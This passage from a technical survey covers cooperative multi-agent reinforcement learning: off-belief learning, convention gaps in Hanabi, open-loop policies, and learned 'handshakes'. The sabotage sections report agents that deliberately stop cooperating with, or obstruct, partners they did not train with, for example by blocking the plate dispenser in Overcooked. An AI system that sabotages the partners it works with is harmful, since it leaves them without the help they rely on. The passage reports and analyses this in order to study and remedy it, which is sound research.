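The light is an arbitrary signal and removing the barrier is a grounded one. The difference shows up in how Bob should form his belief. After one action a′ by the partner and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives

belief(s) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s, a′) × π(a′ | s)

for each possible hidden state s. P(s) is how likely s was to begin with. P(o | s, a′) is the chance of observing o in that state after that action, and comes from the rules of the game. The last factor, π(a′ | s), is the chance that the partner would have acted this way in s, and depends on the partner's policy.

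If Alice removes the barrier and Bob sees a cat, P(o | s, a′) is zero if the animal is a dog, so Bob can be certain it is a cat whatever he thinks of Alice's policy. If he sees the light on, P(o | s, a′) is the same for both animals, so only π(a′ | s) can move his belief away from 50–50. Leaving π(a′ | s) out of the calculation gives the grounded belief, which needs no assumption about the partner.

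One action can carry both grounded and conventional information. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green is grounded. If the partners have a convention of naming colours only for playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable. A new partner can rely on the colour but can't assume that the card is playable.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning trains agents to act on the grounded belief. It needs a base policy, π₀, which usually picks legal actions at random, and produces a new policy, π₁, in these steps:

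1. Let π₀ play many games, and train a network on them to estimate the hidden state from a player's history. In Hanabi, the network estimates the player's own hand.
2. Begin a game with π₁. On each turn, the player chooses an action from its history as usual.
3. Draw a new hidden state from the network's estimate and apply the same action there. Let the partner reply with π₁ in this imagined version of the game.
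4. Add the rewards from the imagined exchange to the estimated value of the player's next turn, and use the total to update the value of the action.
5. Continue the actual game from its actual state.

The value of an action a after history h is therefore

Q(a | h) = E[ reward for a + later rewards under π₁ ], with the hidden state drawn from the belief under π₀

The agent interprets past actions as though everyone had followed π₀, but expects everyone to follow π₁ from now on. π₁ selects each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T), so it favours actions with higher values. A higher temperature T makes the selection more random.

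Off-belief learning keeps the light in Cat and Dog from acquiring a meaning. Suppose that early in training Alice happens to turn it on mostly for cats. In self-play, Bob would learn to guess "cat" when the light is on, and this would become their code. Off-belief learning instead replaces the real animal with a newly drawn one before scoring Bob's guess. The draw assumes that Alice acts at random and so uses the light equally often for both animals. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average, and Bob does better to bail out for 0.5.

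If Bob can see the pet, the newly drawn animal must match what he sees, and guessing correctly earns 10. For Alice, the light is therefore worth 0.5, bailing out is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 5. All ten runs learned to remove the barrier and scored 5, both with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

Hu and colleagues point out that self-play agents would still develop conventions if they were given the grounded belief as an extra input, and the input would lose its meaning.

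The method can be repeated, with level 2 using level 1 as its base policy, level 3 using level 2, and so on. A level-1 player tends to share facts about useful cards, so a level-2 player who gets a hint can infer that the hinted card is probably useful. If a partner passes up an action that looks good, a level-2 player can also infer that the partner knows of a reason against it. These inferences go beyond literal content, but they are based on the behaviour of the level below, not on accidents of one training run.

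#### What the method guarantees

Hu and colleagues proved that each base policy leads to exactly one π₁ for any T above zero. On the last turn of a game, the belief is fixed and no turns follow, so every action has a definite value. Those values determine what the player will do, which determines the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. Agents from separate runs should therefore play together as well as agents from the same run.

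They also proved that a new level can score at most t_max × T/e below its base policy, where t_max is the maximum number of steps and e is about 2.718. This maximum shortfall approaches zero as T does. If π₀ ignores private information, π₁ approaches the best grounded policy. Unlike Other-Play, off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries.

The proof of uniqueness requires players to take turns. If they act simultaneously in a one-round game, the method is the same as self-play and can settle on either of two equal solutions. Designers can avoid this by putting the moves in order and hiding the first player's move from the second. In the swerving game, the second robot would then assume the first had moved at random and would slow down, for a score of 1. However, the order designers choose can change the resulting policy.

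In theory, the light in Cat and Dog should still mean nothing at higher levels, because level 1 treats both animals alike. In practice, separate training runs began to diverge. Some situations occur so rarely that their estimated values are noisy, and each further level amplifies the noise. It is also unclear how well the method works when agents come from different implementations, since Wolski and colleagues tested this only for Other-Play.

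The method gives up the extra reward from a shared code. Level 1 earns 5 in Cat and Dog, even with a partner who would have understood the light. Hayler and colleagues point out that it would also ignore a code the two players had established earlier in the same episode, because it treats all of the partner's past actions as random.

#### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained five two-player agents at each level and tested them in self-play, in cross-play, and with a bot trained to imitate human games. For comparison, the table includes SAD and a version of Other-Play with the same network design as the off-belief agents.

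| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 of 25 points using only literal information. It had already identified the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Playing without conventions lowers the self-play score by about 3 points, and level 4 recovers nearly all of them while staying compatible across runs. The high-entropy self-play agents described earlier have since overtaken off-belief learning in cross-play.

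Tests with two other partners show that Other-Play leaves some conventions in place. Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to get a partner to play a card. Hu and colleagues trained another bot to prefer colour hints by rewarding them early in training. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a rank-hinting Other-Play agent but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting bot. Hanabi's symmetries only rearrange the colours, so none turns a rank convention into a colour convention.

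The later levels of off-belief learning also favour some conventions over others. Level 4 averaged 21.78 with the colour-hinting bot and 14.46 with the rank-hinting one. Its conventions are therefore not universal, even though all its runs agree with each other.

### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

A low cross-play score suggests that agents relied on conventions, but doesn't show which ones or when. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look at how often players succeed with cards they had little literal reason to play. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

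Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Excluding the visible cards, eight possible copies remain, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards more than 3/8 of the time, the gap is positive.

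The table gives the results for off-belief agents in self-play and for pairs of human players on the website hanab.live. The gap is in percentage points.

| Players | Literal prediction of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
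| Human players | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

At higher levels, agents play cards that look riskier when hints are read literally, yet from level 2 on, only 2–3% of their plays fail. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) traced about three quarters of the gap between level 5's expected and actual failure rates to the habit of playing a card immediately after a partner names its colour. On a literal reading, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do, because both players treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable.

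The habit hurts play with a partner that doesn't share this rule. When level 5 played with level 1, 13.3% of level 5's plays right after a colour hint failed. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two copies of level 1 averaged 21.09.

#### Blocking the conventions

To measure how much the conventions added to the score, Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from using them. They sorted plays into situations by features such as which hints had touched the card and how long ago, and selected eight that contributed heavily to the gap. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a blocked situation, it had to take its next-best action instead. When the situations were blocked one at a time, over the same 1,000 decks, the losses added up to 0.77 game points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points.

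The likely reason is that the agents could use a hint's meaning in another situation as long as one remained open. A separate test shows this for colour hints. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they made many of the same plays a turn later, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When they could never play a card if hints had revealed only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

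Part of any such loss comes from disruption alone. Blocking the largest of the eight situations lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking plays at random equally often lowered it by 0.27. The agents also had no chance to retrain, which might have recovered some of the loss. A situation's contribution to the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the agents depend on it.

#### What a positive gap can and cannot establish

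Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. If the first and third conditions hold, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond what the choices literally convey. It does not prove that the players share a convention, or even that the player drew any inference from those choices.

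If one player tends to hint at playable cards and the other plays whatever card the last hint touched, their plays will fail less often than the hints' literal meaning would predict, without the players having agreed on anything. In simulations of partners who hint at playable cards, this gap ranged from 1.15 to 15.50 percentage points. Level 1's gap of 1.57 points could have a similar origin, because its training gives it a reason to hint at useful cards even though it reads hints literally.

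A gap near zero can be misleading too. An agent that plays only cards it is sure of has a gap of zero, whatever its partner's hints convey. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. When level 1 played with level 5, its overall gap was 0.1, but its gap on cards that no hint had touched was −19.5.

The players in the human games had learned conventions that the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. One is the "finesse", where a player hints at one card to get a partner to play a different one. After a colour hint to another card, these players sometimes played a card that no hint had touched. The literal prediction was that 69.6% of those plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. Off-belief agents at level 5 rarely make such plays, yet they averaged 24.16 points against 18.52 for the human games. A larger gap between predicted and actual failure rates therefore doesn't mean better play.

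The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed earlier games between people and three rule-based programs, two of which chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The literal prediction was that 38–41% of people's plays would fail with each program. The actual rates were 14.4% and 17.6% with those two programs, and 34.4% with the third.

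## Conventions that ignore what agents observe

The codes in Hanabi and in the Cat and Dog game carry hidden information from one agent to another. Agents that train together can also settle on behaviour that makes such information unnecessary. Much of an agent's uncertainty is about what its teammates will do next, and it can predict a teammate that always does the same thing without observing it. Similarly, two removal workers who carry sofas down the same staircase every day can stop watching each other, but this habit stops working when a new colleague replaces one of them.

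### Open-loop policies

An open-loop policy chooses each action from the time step and the agent's identity, ignoring all observations. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) explain in *SMACv2* that such a policy is good enough if a task always starts in the same state and nothing in it happens by chance. The best joint policy then leads through the same states every time, so each agent can play back its part of a fixed sequence of actions, however little of the state it sees.

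Ellis and colleagues found that agents could often do well without observing the battlefield in SMAC, a popular benchmark in which each agent controls one army unit in the video game StarCraft II. Units normally see part of the battlefield, but each scenario always began with the same units in the same places. The researchers trained agents that received only the time step and their own number. These agents did worse overall than agents with normal observations, but they did just as well on several maps. On all but four maps, at least one of two standard algorithms learned a good policy from this limited input.

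To prevent this, SMACv2 randomizes the units and their starting positions in each episode, and open-loop agents no longer succeed. Ellis and colleagues also wanted partial observability to be "meaningful", so that one agent sees something that matters to a teammate's choice but that the teammate can't work out alone. So in a harder version of the benchmark, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it.

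### The Prediction Game

In their 2025 paper on multi-agent beliefs, Tessera and colleagues studied a much simpler task, the Prediction Game, where the only thing hidden from an agent is what its teammates do. At each step, each of the four agents makes a move and predicts the moves the other three are making at the same time. It sees only the previous moves of its two neighbours. The team shares a reward for accurate predictions.

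The researchers trained four kinds of agents with independent PPO, using ten seeds for each kind. One kind had a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, and another had a feed-forward network, which responds only to the latest observation. The other two were "blind" versions of these networks that received no observations, not even the time step or their own past moves.

All four kinds scored between 8.94 and 9.97, out of an apparent maximum of 10. The blind feed-forward agents reached 9.23. Their input never changes, so they must use the same action probabilities at every step, and they can be this predictable only by making the same move almost every time. By Ellis and colleagues' argument, this works because the game involves no chance, so an open-loop policy can get every prediction right.

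These conventions are also arbitrary. If each of four agents can settle on any of four moves, the team has 4⁴ = 256 equally good ways to repeat itself. Four agents from four different runs would predict one another's moves correctly only about one time in four and score about 2.5.

#### Measuring what agents use

To find out how much the agents relied on their observations, Tessera and colleagues used mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another:

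I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers every combination of values x and y. Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In a kitchen with two equally common orders, the mutual information between what the second cook sees and which soup that cook makes is 1 bit if the cook always follows the onion signal. It is zero if the cook picks a soup at random or always makes tomato soup.

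At each step of the Prediction Game, an agent chooses its own move and makes three predictions. Each of these four choices has four options, so together they can carry at most 4 × 2 = 8 bits. Tessera and colleagues found that actions had low mutual information with both observations and the recurrent network's memory.

Low mutual information means that the agents managed without their observations, but it doesn't measure how they would respond to different ones. If an agent's neighbours keep repeating the same moves, its observation hardly ever changes, so the mutual information must be close to zero however the policy would respond to a change.

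### Replacing two of the four agents

Tessera and colleagues next replaced two of the trained agents with simple programs that don't learn. Each program repeats a move for a set number of steps, then goes on to the next, and returns to the first move after the fourth. It starts each episode at a random point in this cycle. With three steps per move, it might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0.

The table gives average scores, with confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is a calculation explained below.

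| Agents | Four learners | Two learners, two cyclic partners | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 (4.41–5.20) | 4.99 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 (3.26–4.81) | 4.86 |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 (4.18–4.95) | 4.65 |
| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 (4.25–4.99) | 4.74 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude from the drop that the learned conventions are brittle. But the scores are close to what two learners would get if their convention with each other were still intact. Each learner predicts three moves, one by the other learner and two by the new partners. If it always gets the first right and has a one-in-four chance with each of the others, the share of correct predictions is

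(1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3 = ½

which gives a score of 5. If the learners could no longer predict each other either, they would score 2.5. The last column of the table makes the same calculation but replaces the 1 with the accuracy that each kind of agent had reached with its training partners. Three of the four results lie within the confidence intervals, and the fourth is just above its interval.

The calculation assumes that each correct prediction counts separately, which fits the paper's description of the reward as prediction accuracy. The printed formula is different:

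Rₜ = 1/(N − 1) × (number of agents whose predictions are all correct)

With N = 4, a perfect team would earn 4/3 per step, and an agent with two correct predictions out of three would earn nothing. A learner that had to guess both new partners' moves would be fully correct only one time in 16, so the scores would have fallen much further than they did.

The blind agents could not have avoided low scores. They could not tell where in its cycle a partner had started, so they would have had to guess under any policy.

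The agents with observations could have done better. Suppose each new partner holds a move for three steps, an episode lasts ten steps, and a learner can see both partners. If the learner predicts that each partner will repeat its last move, it is right on six of the nine steps after the first. Together with correct predictions of the other learner, this would bring the score to about 7.5. But the agents with observations scored about the same as the blind ones, so they probably made little use of what they saw. Their training partners had hardly varied their moves, so training had never rewarded the agents for following a change.

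### Training with partners that vary

The same networks can learn to use their observations. Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two of the cyclic programs. The recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles well, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. Mutual information between observations and actions, and between memory and actions, was also much higher than among four learners.

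Memory helps here because a single observation doesn't show when a neighbour will change its action. A feed-forward agent that sees its neighbour play 2 can't tell whether this is the first 2 in a row or the third. A recurrent agent can keep count and predict the change.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in two-player Overcooked, in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used kitchens where an agent's best policy depends on hidden characteristics of its partner. Recurrent agents learned to represent their partner's abilities when they could influence what the partner did, although nobody had designed them to model partners.

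Tessera and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the training task and propose changing it first. If partners or starting conditions vary in ways that agents can only discover by observing, a fixed routine no longer works well. This removes the incentive to ignore observations, but agents still have an incentive to develop a private code such as the onion signal.

### An audit of 37 tasks

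Some established benchmarks also reward agents that observe nothing. In MABrax, separate agents control the body parts of a simulated robot and must work together to move it forward. Tessera and colleagues found that blind agents still did fairly well on several robots.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended the analysis to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with independent PPO and, except in the original Overcooked, with MAPPO, a variant whose training can draw on information from all the agents. Even with MAPPO, each agent acts only on its own observations once trained. The audit asks four questions about the trained teams:

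- *Does memory help?* Recurrent agents have to score significantly higher than feed-forward agents over ten matched seeds. Their memory also has to carry information about their actions that the current observation doesn't.
- *Does a teammate's private information predict an agent's action?* The measure is how much a teammate's history and current observation reveal about the action, beyond what the agent's own history and observation reveal.
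- *Are actions coupled at the same moment?* The measure is how much one agent's action reveals about another's simultaneous action, beyond what their current observations reveal. Agents that have settled on different roles might show such coupling.
- *Is there influence over time?* The measure is how much a teammate's past reveals about an agent's next action, beyond what the agent's own past reveals.

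The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC, and MPE is a set of small tasks in which agents move and communicate.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
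| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Two-player Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The three MPE tasks show how the distribution of information affects what agents learn. In one, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and has to direct a listener through a narrow message channel. This task produced the most influence over time. In another, agents have to cover different landmarks without any messages, and a teammate's private information predicted their actions best. In the third, where each agent sees the other's goal and can send detailed messages at every step, agents made the least use of history.

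Private information predicted actions in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens and in nine of the 11 in OvercookedV2, which hides information from the players. Influence over time appeared in two of the original kitchens and all 11 newer ones, and same-moment coupling appeared in all five original kitchens and nine of the newer ones. Tessera and colleagues take the increase in kitchens where private information predicted actions as a sign that their measure works, because it matches what the designers of OvercookedV2 intended.

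The comparison is not quite even, though, because a scenario counts as soon as any agent under any training method exceeds the threshold, and OvercookedV2 had four combinations of algorithm and network where the original had two. A small difference remains when the comparison is limited to one combination, feed-forward agents trained with independent PPO. For these agents, the private-information measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.01 and 0.08 in the original kitchens and between 0.07 and 0.11 in the six layouts new in OvercookedV2.

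#### Why memory may seem not to help

Memory made no significant difference in any Overcooked kitchen or in Hanabi, but a good player might still need it. In most of the kitchens, the recurrent agents scored lower than the feed-forward ones, by a median of about 61 points in one OvercookedV2 layout. An agent with memory could always ignore it, so the lower scores suggest that the recurrent networks were harder to train.

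In Hanabi, the recurrent agents led by only 0.28 points. The 2026 paper attributes this to training methods that failed to exploit memory. The 2025 experiments suggest that the agents' constant view of the entire discard pile also contributed, because it left them less to remember.

Both comparisons also use self-play scores. Memory can matter more with strangers, as the high-entropy experiments in Hanabi suggest.

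#### How reliable the measures are

The private-information counts need particular care because the exact value of the measure is zero for every team in the audit. Each agent chooses its action from its own history alone, so a teammate's history adds no information about that action once the agent's full history is known.

The estimates are above zero because the same history seldom occurs twice in a limited sample. The estimation method therefore groups histories that are similar but not identical, and a teammate's history can help tell them apart. The estimates may still reflect how much the agents' views differ, which would explain the contrast between the two versions of Overcooked. They can't show that an agent acted on something only its teammate knew.

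The measure of history use has the same problem. Feed-forward agents have no memory, so they can't use past observations. Yet the measure gave these agents values between 0.10 and 0.17 in the original Overcooked kitchens.

To correct for errors, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within an episode, recompute the measures, and count a value only if it exceeds the average from the shuffled data. But shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations, so the shuffled data doesn't reproduce this error.

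Small values are another difficulty. Same-moment coupling in Overcooked never exceeded 0.02, yet it counts as present in 14 of the 16 kitchens. By default, the accompanying software (documented in PyPI's *dec pomdp diagnostics*) flags a value only if it exceeds the shuffled average by at least 0.01. The documentation describes these flags as guidance, not a strict test.

Estimates can also vary widely between studies. Tessera and colleagues (2025) put the mutual information between observations and actions in Hanabi at 69% of its maximum. The 2026 audit used a different scale and put it at 10–14% of the uncertainty about the action.

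#### Prediction, cause and new partners

Even an exact measure would only show how well one thing predicts another. Suppose the first cook sees each order one step before the second cook does, and both start to fetch the right ingredient as soon as they see the order. The first cook's past then predicts the second cook's next action, so the measure would show influence over time even if neither cook pays any attention to the other.

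For one test in the audit, Tessera and colleagues added random noise to what agents observed in two MPE tasks. Scores fell further in the task where actions depended more on observations. A policy that ignores its observations may therefore cope well with a faulty sensor, even though it can't adapt to a partner that behaves differently.

The audit did not measure play with new partners, and its measures could not detect a clash between two teams' codes from one team's play alone. Mutual information stays the same when signals swap meanings, so two pairs of cooks with opposite onion codes would get identical values on every measure.

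## Handshakes between agents and how they break

An agent with a fixed routine treats every partner alike, but other agents use a partner's early actions to work out whether it trained with them, and cooperate only if it did.

Researchers use the word "handshake" in two ways. Loosely, it means any learned exchange of signals that starts joint work, such as one cook setting out an ingredient and the other responding to it. Strictly, it means a test in which an agent does something that only a partner from its own training would answer in a particular way, and the agent's later behaviour depends on the answer. A loose handshake breaks when the partner misreads the signal, while a strict one breaks whenever the agent meets a partner it didn't train with, even if that partner could do the job well.

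### The secret handshake

The strict sense goes back to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones reproduce faster. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In a population that always chooses A, a lone B-player earns nothing. Robson (2010; first published in 1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, imagines a mutant with a costless signal that chooses B with anyone who also sends the signal and A with everyone else. It earns 1 with the old population and 2 with its own kind, so it spreads. The mutant can fail to spread if the population already uses every available signal, as *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out. Where players can gain by cheating each other, *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how later mutants can fake the handshake and then defect.

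Trained programs can develop handshakes without anyone designing them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect and then see each other's choice. They evolved three small programs to take over populations in which half the players initially used a rival strategy. Two of the three developed a handshake. One opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect, and goes on to cooperate only if its opponent has done the same. The program without a handshake was the only one trained with random errors, which affected 1% of moves. Errors would make a handshake less reliable, which could explain why this program didn't develop one, but it also differed from the others in size and in the population it trained for.

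### A plate in an odd place

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate the problem with the original Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen:

1. The first cook leaves a plate in an odd place.
2. A partner from the same training picks it up. A stranger, to whom the plate means nothing, keeps fetching onions.
3. If the plate is still there, the first cook stops cooperating, for example by doing nothing for the rest of the episode.

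The stranger may divide the work exactly as the trained partner does, so the two could have cooked together without difficulty.

This behaviour comes from a particular kind of training. To prepare an agent for strangers, researchers often train it with a varied population of partners, which they first have to create. Rewarding partners for acting differently doesn't guarantee useful variety, because two cooks who walk different routes round a counter may still be perfectly compatible. Some methods therefore reward policies for being incompatible. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, describe one called LIPO, which trains each policy π to maximise its self-play score minus a weighted cross-play score:

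J(π, π) − α max J(π, πₖ)

The maximum picks out the most compatible of the other policies πₖ in the population, and α sets the weight on incompatibility. The table shows invented scores for three candidate policies, with α = 0.5.

| New policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks like an existing policy | 100 | 98 | 51 |
| Uses a different convention | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Cooks like an existing policy, but with a handshake | 98 | 0 | 98 |

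The handshake succeeds in training even though it adds no new way of cooking. Moving the plate takes a little time in self-play, but refusing to cooperate after a failed test doesn't lower the self-play score, because a trained partner always passes. The agent only needs to observe some difference between self-play and cross-play, which Sarkar and colleagues note can appear as early as the second timestep.

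### Sabotage in Hanabi

Researchers call the refusal to cooperate "sabotage". Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured it by counting how often agents played cards that hints had already shown to be unplayable. They compared agents from their own method, ADVERSITY, with baseline agents that played three quarters of their training games in self-play and one quarter with an existing agent, with the reward inverted in the latter games.

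| Existing agent | Score with it, baseline | Sabotages per game, baseline | Score with it, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-hinting bot | 0.00 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Colour-hinting bot | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Bot trained on human games | 0.00 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

Both methods produced agents that scored about 24 with their own partners. The baseline agents also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with the existing agents they had not trained against, so unfamiliar partners in general, rather than one particular opponent, probably triggered the sabotage. The sabotage count for the colour-hinting bot understates the problem, because a colour hint alone rarely proves that a card is unplayable. With that bot, the baseline agent played cards it knew nothing about.

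#### Reinterpreting the hidden cards

ADVERSITY prevents sabotage by making the same history compatible with both kinds of partner. It builds on off-belief learning, which scores each action in an imagined version of the game with newly drawn hidden cards. After the agent chooses an action, the program picks one of two ways to score it:

- *As self-play.* The program draws cards that fit the history on the assumption that the agent's own earlier version made all the moves so far. The agent's own policy replies, and the reward counts as usual.
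- *As cross-play.* The program draws cards on the assumption that the existing agent made all the moves so far. The existing agent replies, and the reward counts negatively.

Since either can follow any history, the agent cannot use the history to tell whether it should raise or lower the score. A strange hint no longer reveals that the partner is an outsider, because the usual partner might have given the same hint if the hidden cards were different. The agent still benefits from actions that both work under its own conventions and mislead the existing agent.

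The method reduced sabotage to about the rate at which off-belief agents make such plays by mistake with their own partners, 0.057 per game. Its conventions, however, were not always reproducible. Agents from separate runs scored an average of 24.09 together when they had trained against the rank-hinting bot, but only 8.33 when they had trained against the off-belief agent. ADVERSITY also takes a lot of computation and requires players to take turns and see each other's actions.

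Above all, the method needs hidden information that it can redraw, such as unseen cards. Sarkar and colleagues point out that some observations in Overcooked can occur only in cross-play. If a plate is lying untouched in full view, redrawing hidden information can't produce a kitchen in which a trained partner would have left it there.

### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy, mixed-play, changes what happens after the test rather than how the agent interprets it. In each episode, the program picks a random timestep. Until then, it randomly selects either the new policy or an existing one to choose each player's action, and it discards the rewards. From that step on, the new policy controls both players and the rewards count.

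An episode can therefore reach the untouched plate and then continue as self-play. If the cook stops cooperating at that point, it loses reward it could have earned. Their full method, CoMeDi, trains policies one after another, each to maximise

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_M(π, π*)

Here π* is the most compatible earlier policy, J_M is the mixed-play score and β is its weight. This procedure does not require hidden information. It works by making training cover more situations, which is the subject of the next section.

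#### Blind Bandits and Balance Beam

In Blind Bandits, two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's moves. One reward is easy to find because it depends only on the first player's first move and the second player's last. The other requires every move to be correct. Methods that reward different action sequences usually produced two policies that both earned the easy reward, since many sequences lead to it. Penalising cross-play made the second policy reliably find the other reward. β was zero here because handshakes are impossible when players cannot see what their partners do.

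In Balance Beam, two players stand on a line with five spots. They move at the same time, each by one or two spots, and earn a point if they land together. If they land apart, they lose a small amount that depends on the distance. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. Each player moves twice and sees the result of the first move before making the second, so the first move can serve as a test. The highest possible score is 2.

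| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Games where a player stepped off | Games with a perfect cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, players deliberately ended some cross-play games by stepping off, and they also scored less in self-play. With β at 1, the second policy copied the first in about a quarter of games, although the aim was to train a different one. The policy with β at 0.5 avoided both problems. It scored 1.384 with a hand-written partner that favours the left, compared with 0.384 for the first policy.

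#### The Overcooked user study

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight policies and trained another agent to imitate all of them and play well with itself. Twenty-five people recruited online played 40-second games with this agent and three others. One was produced by the same procedure without mixed-play, one learned from a population that a method called ADAP had rewarded for choosing different actions, and one was trained by plain self-play.

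| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| Without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher than every other agent in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it also beat the average of 3.25 for people playing with an expert human partner. That comparison is less reliable because it involved one expert and eight other people, who played in person.

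The comparison between agents trained with and without mixed-play comes closest to showing how much handshakes harm play with human partners, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Nobody counted sabotage in these games, and the agent trained without mixed-play was also worse at the game. Playing with itself in Coordination Ring, it served 3.06 dishes, while CoMeDi served 5.36.

The gains didn't extend to every simulated partner either. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent scored 4.52 and CoMeDi scored 2.94 with a partner trained using human data.

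### Sabotage that remains

In later experiments, mixed-play reduced sabotage but did not always eliminate it. Loo and colleagues trained groups of eight agents to meet at any of four points in an open area. An agent could sabotage the task by leaving the area, which ended the episode. Agents trained with LIPO did this in 59% of cross-play episodes. With CoMeDi the figure was 9%, and only the last two agents to train did it. Loo and colleagues lowered the figure to 1.1% by starting simulated self-play from every situation that arose in cross-play, whereas CoMeDi switches to self-play at only one point per episode.

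Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found a much worse failure in Cramped Room. Their CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play, where they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

They also showed that sabotage doesn't need a handshake. In the game below, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and both receive the payoff shown.

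| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team's row player plays A and its column player plays C, while the other team's play B and E. Both teams score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, that team loses only 0.1 in self-play, but the player's score with the other team's row player falls from 0 to −1. The incompatibility objective therefore favours D, even though D is worse than C whatever the partner does. The players move once and simultaneously, so they can't test their partners before acting, and concealing the partner's identity can't remove the incentive to play D.

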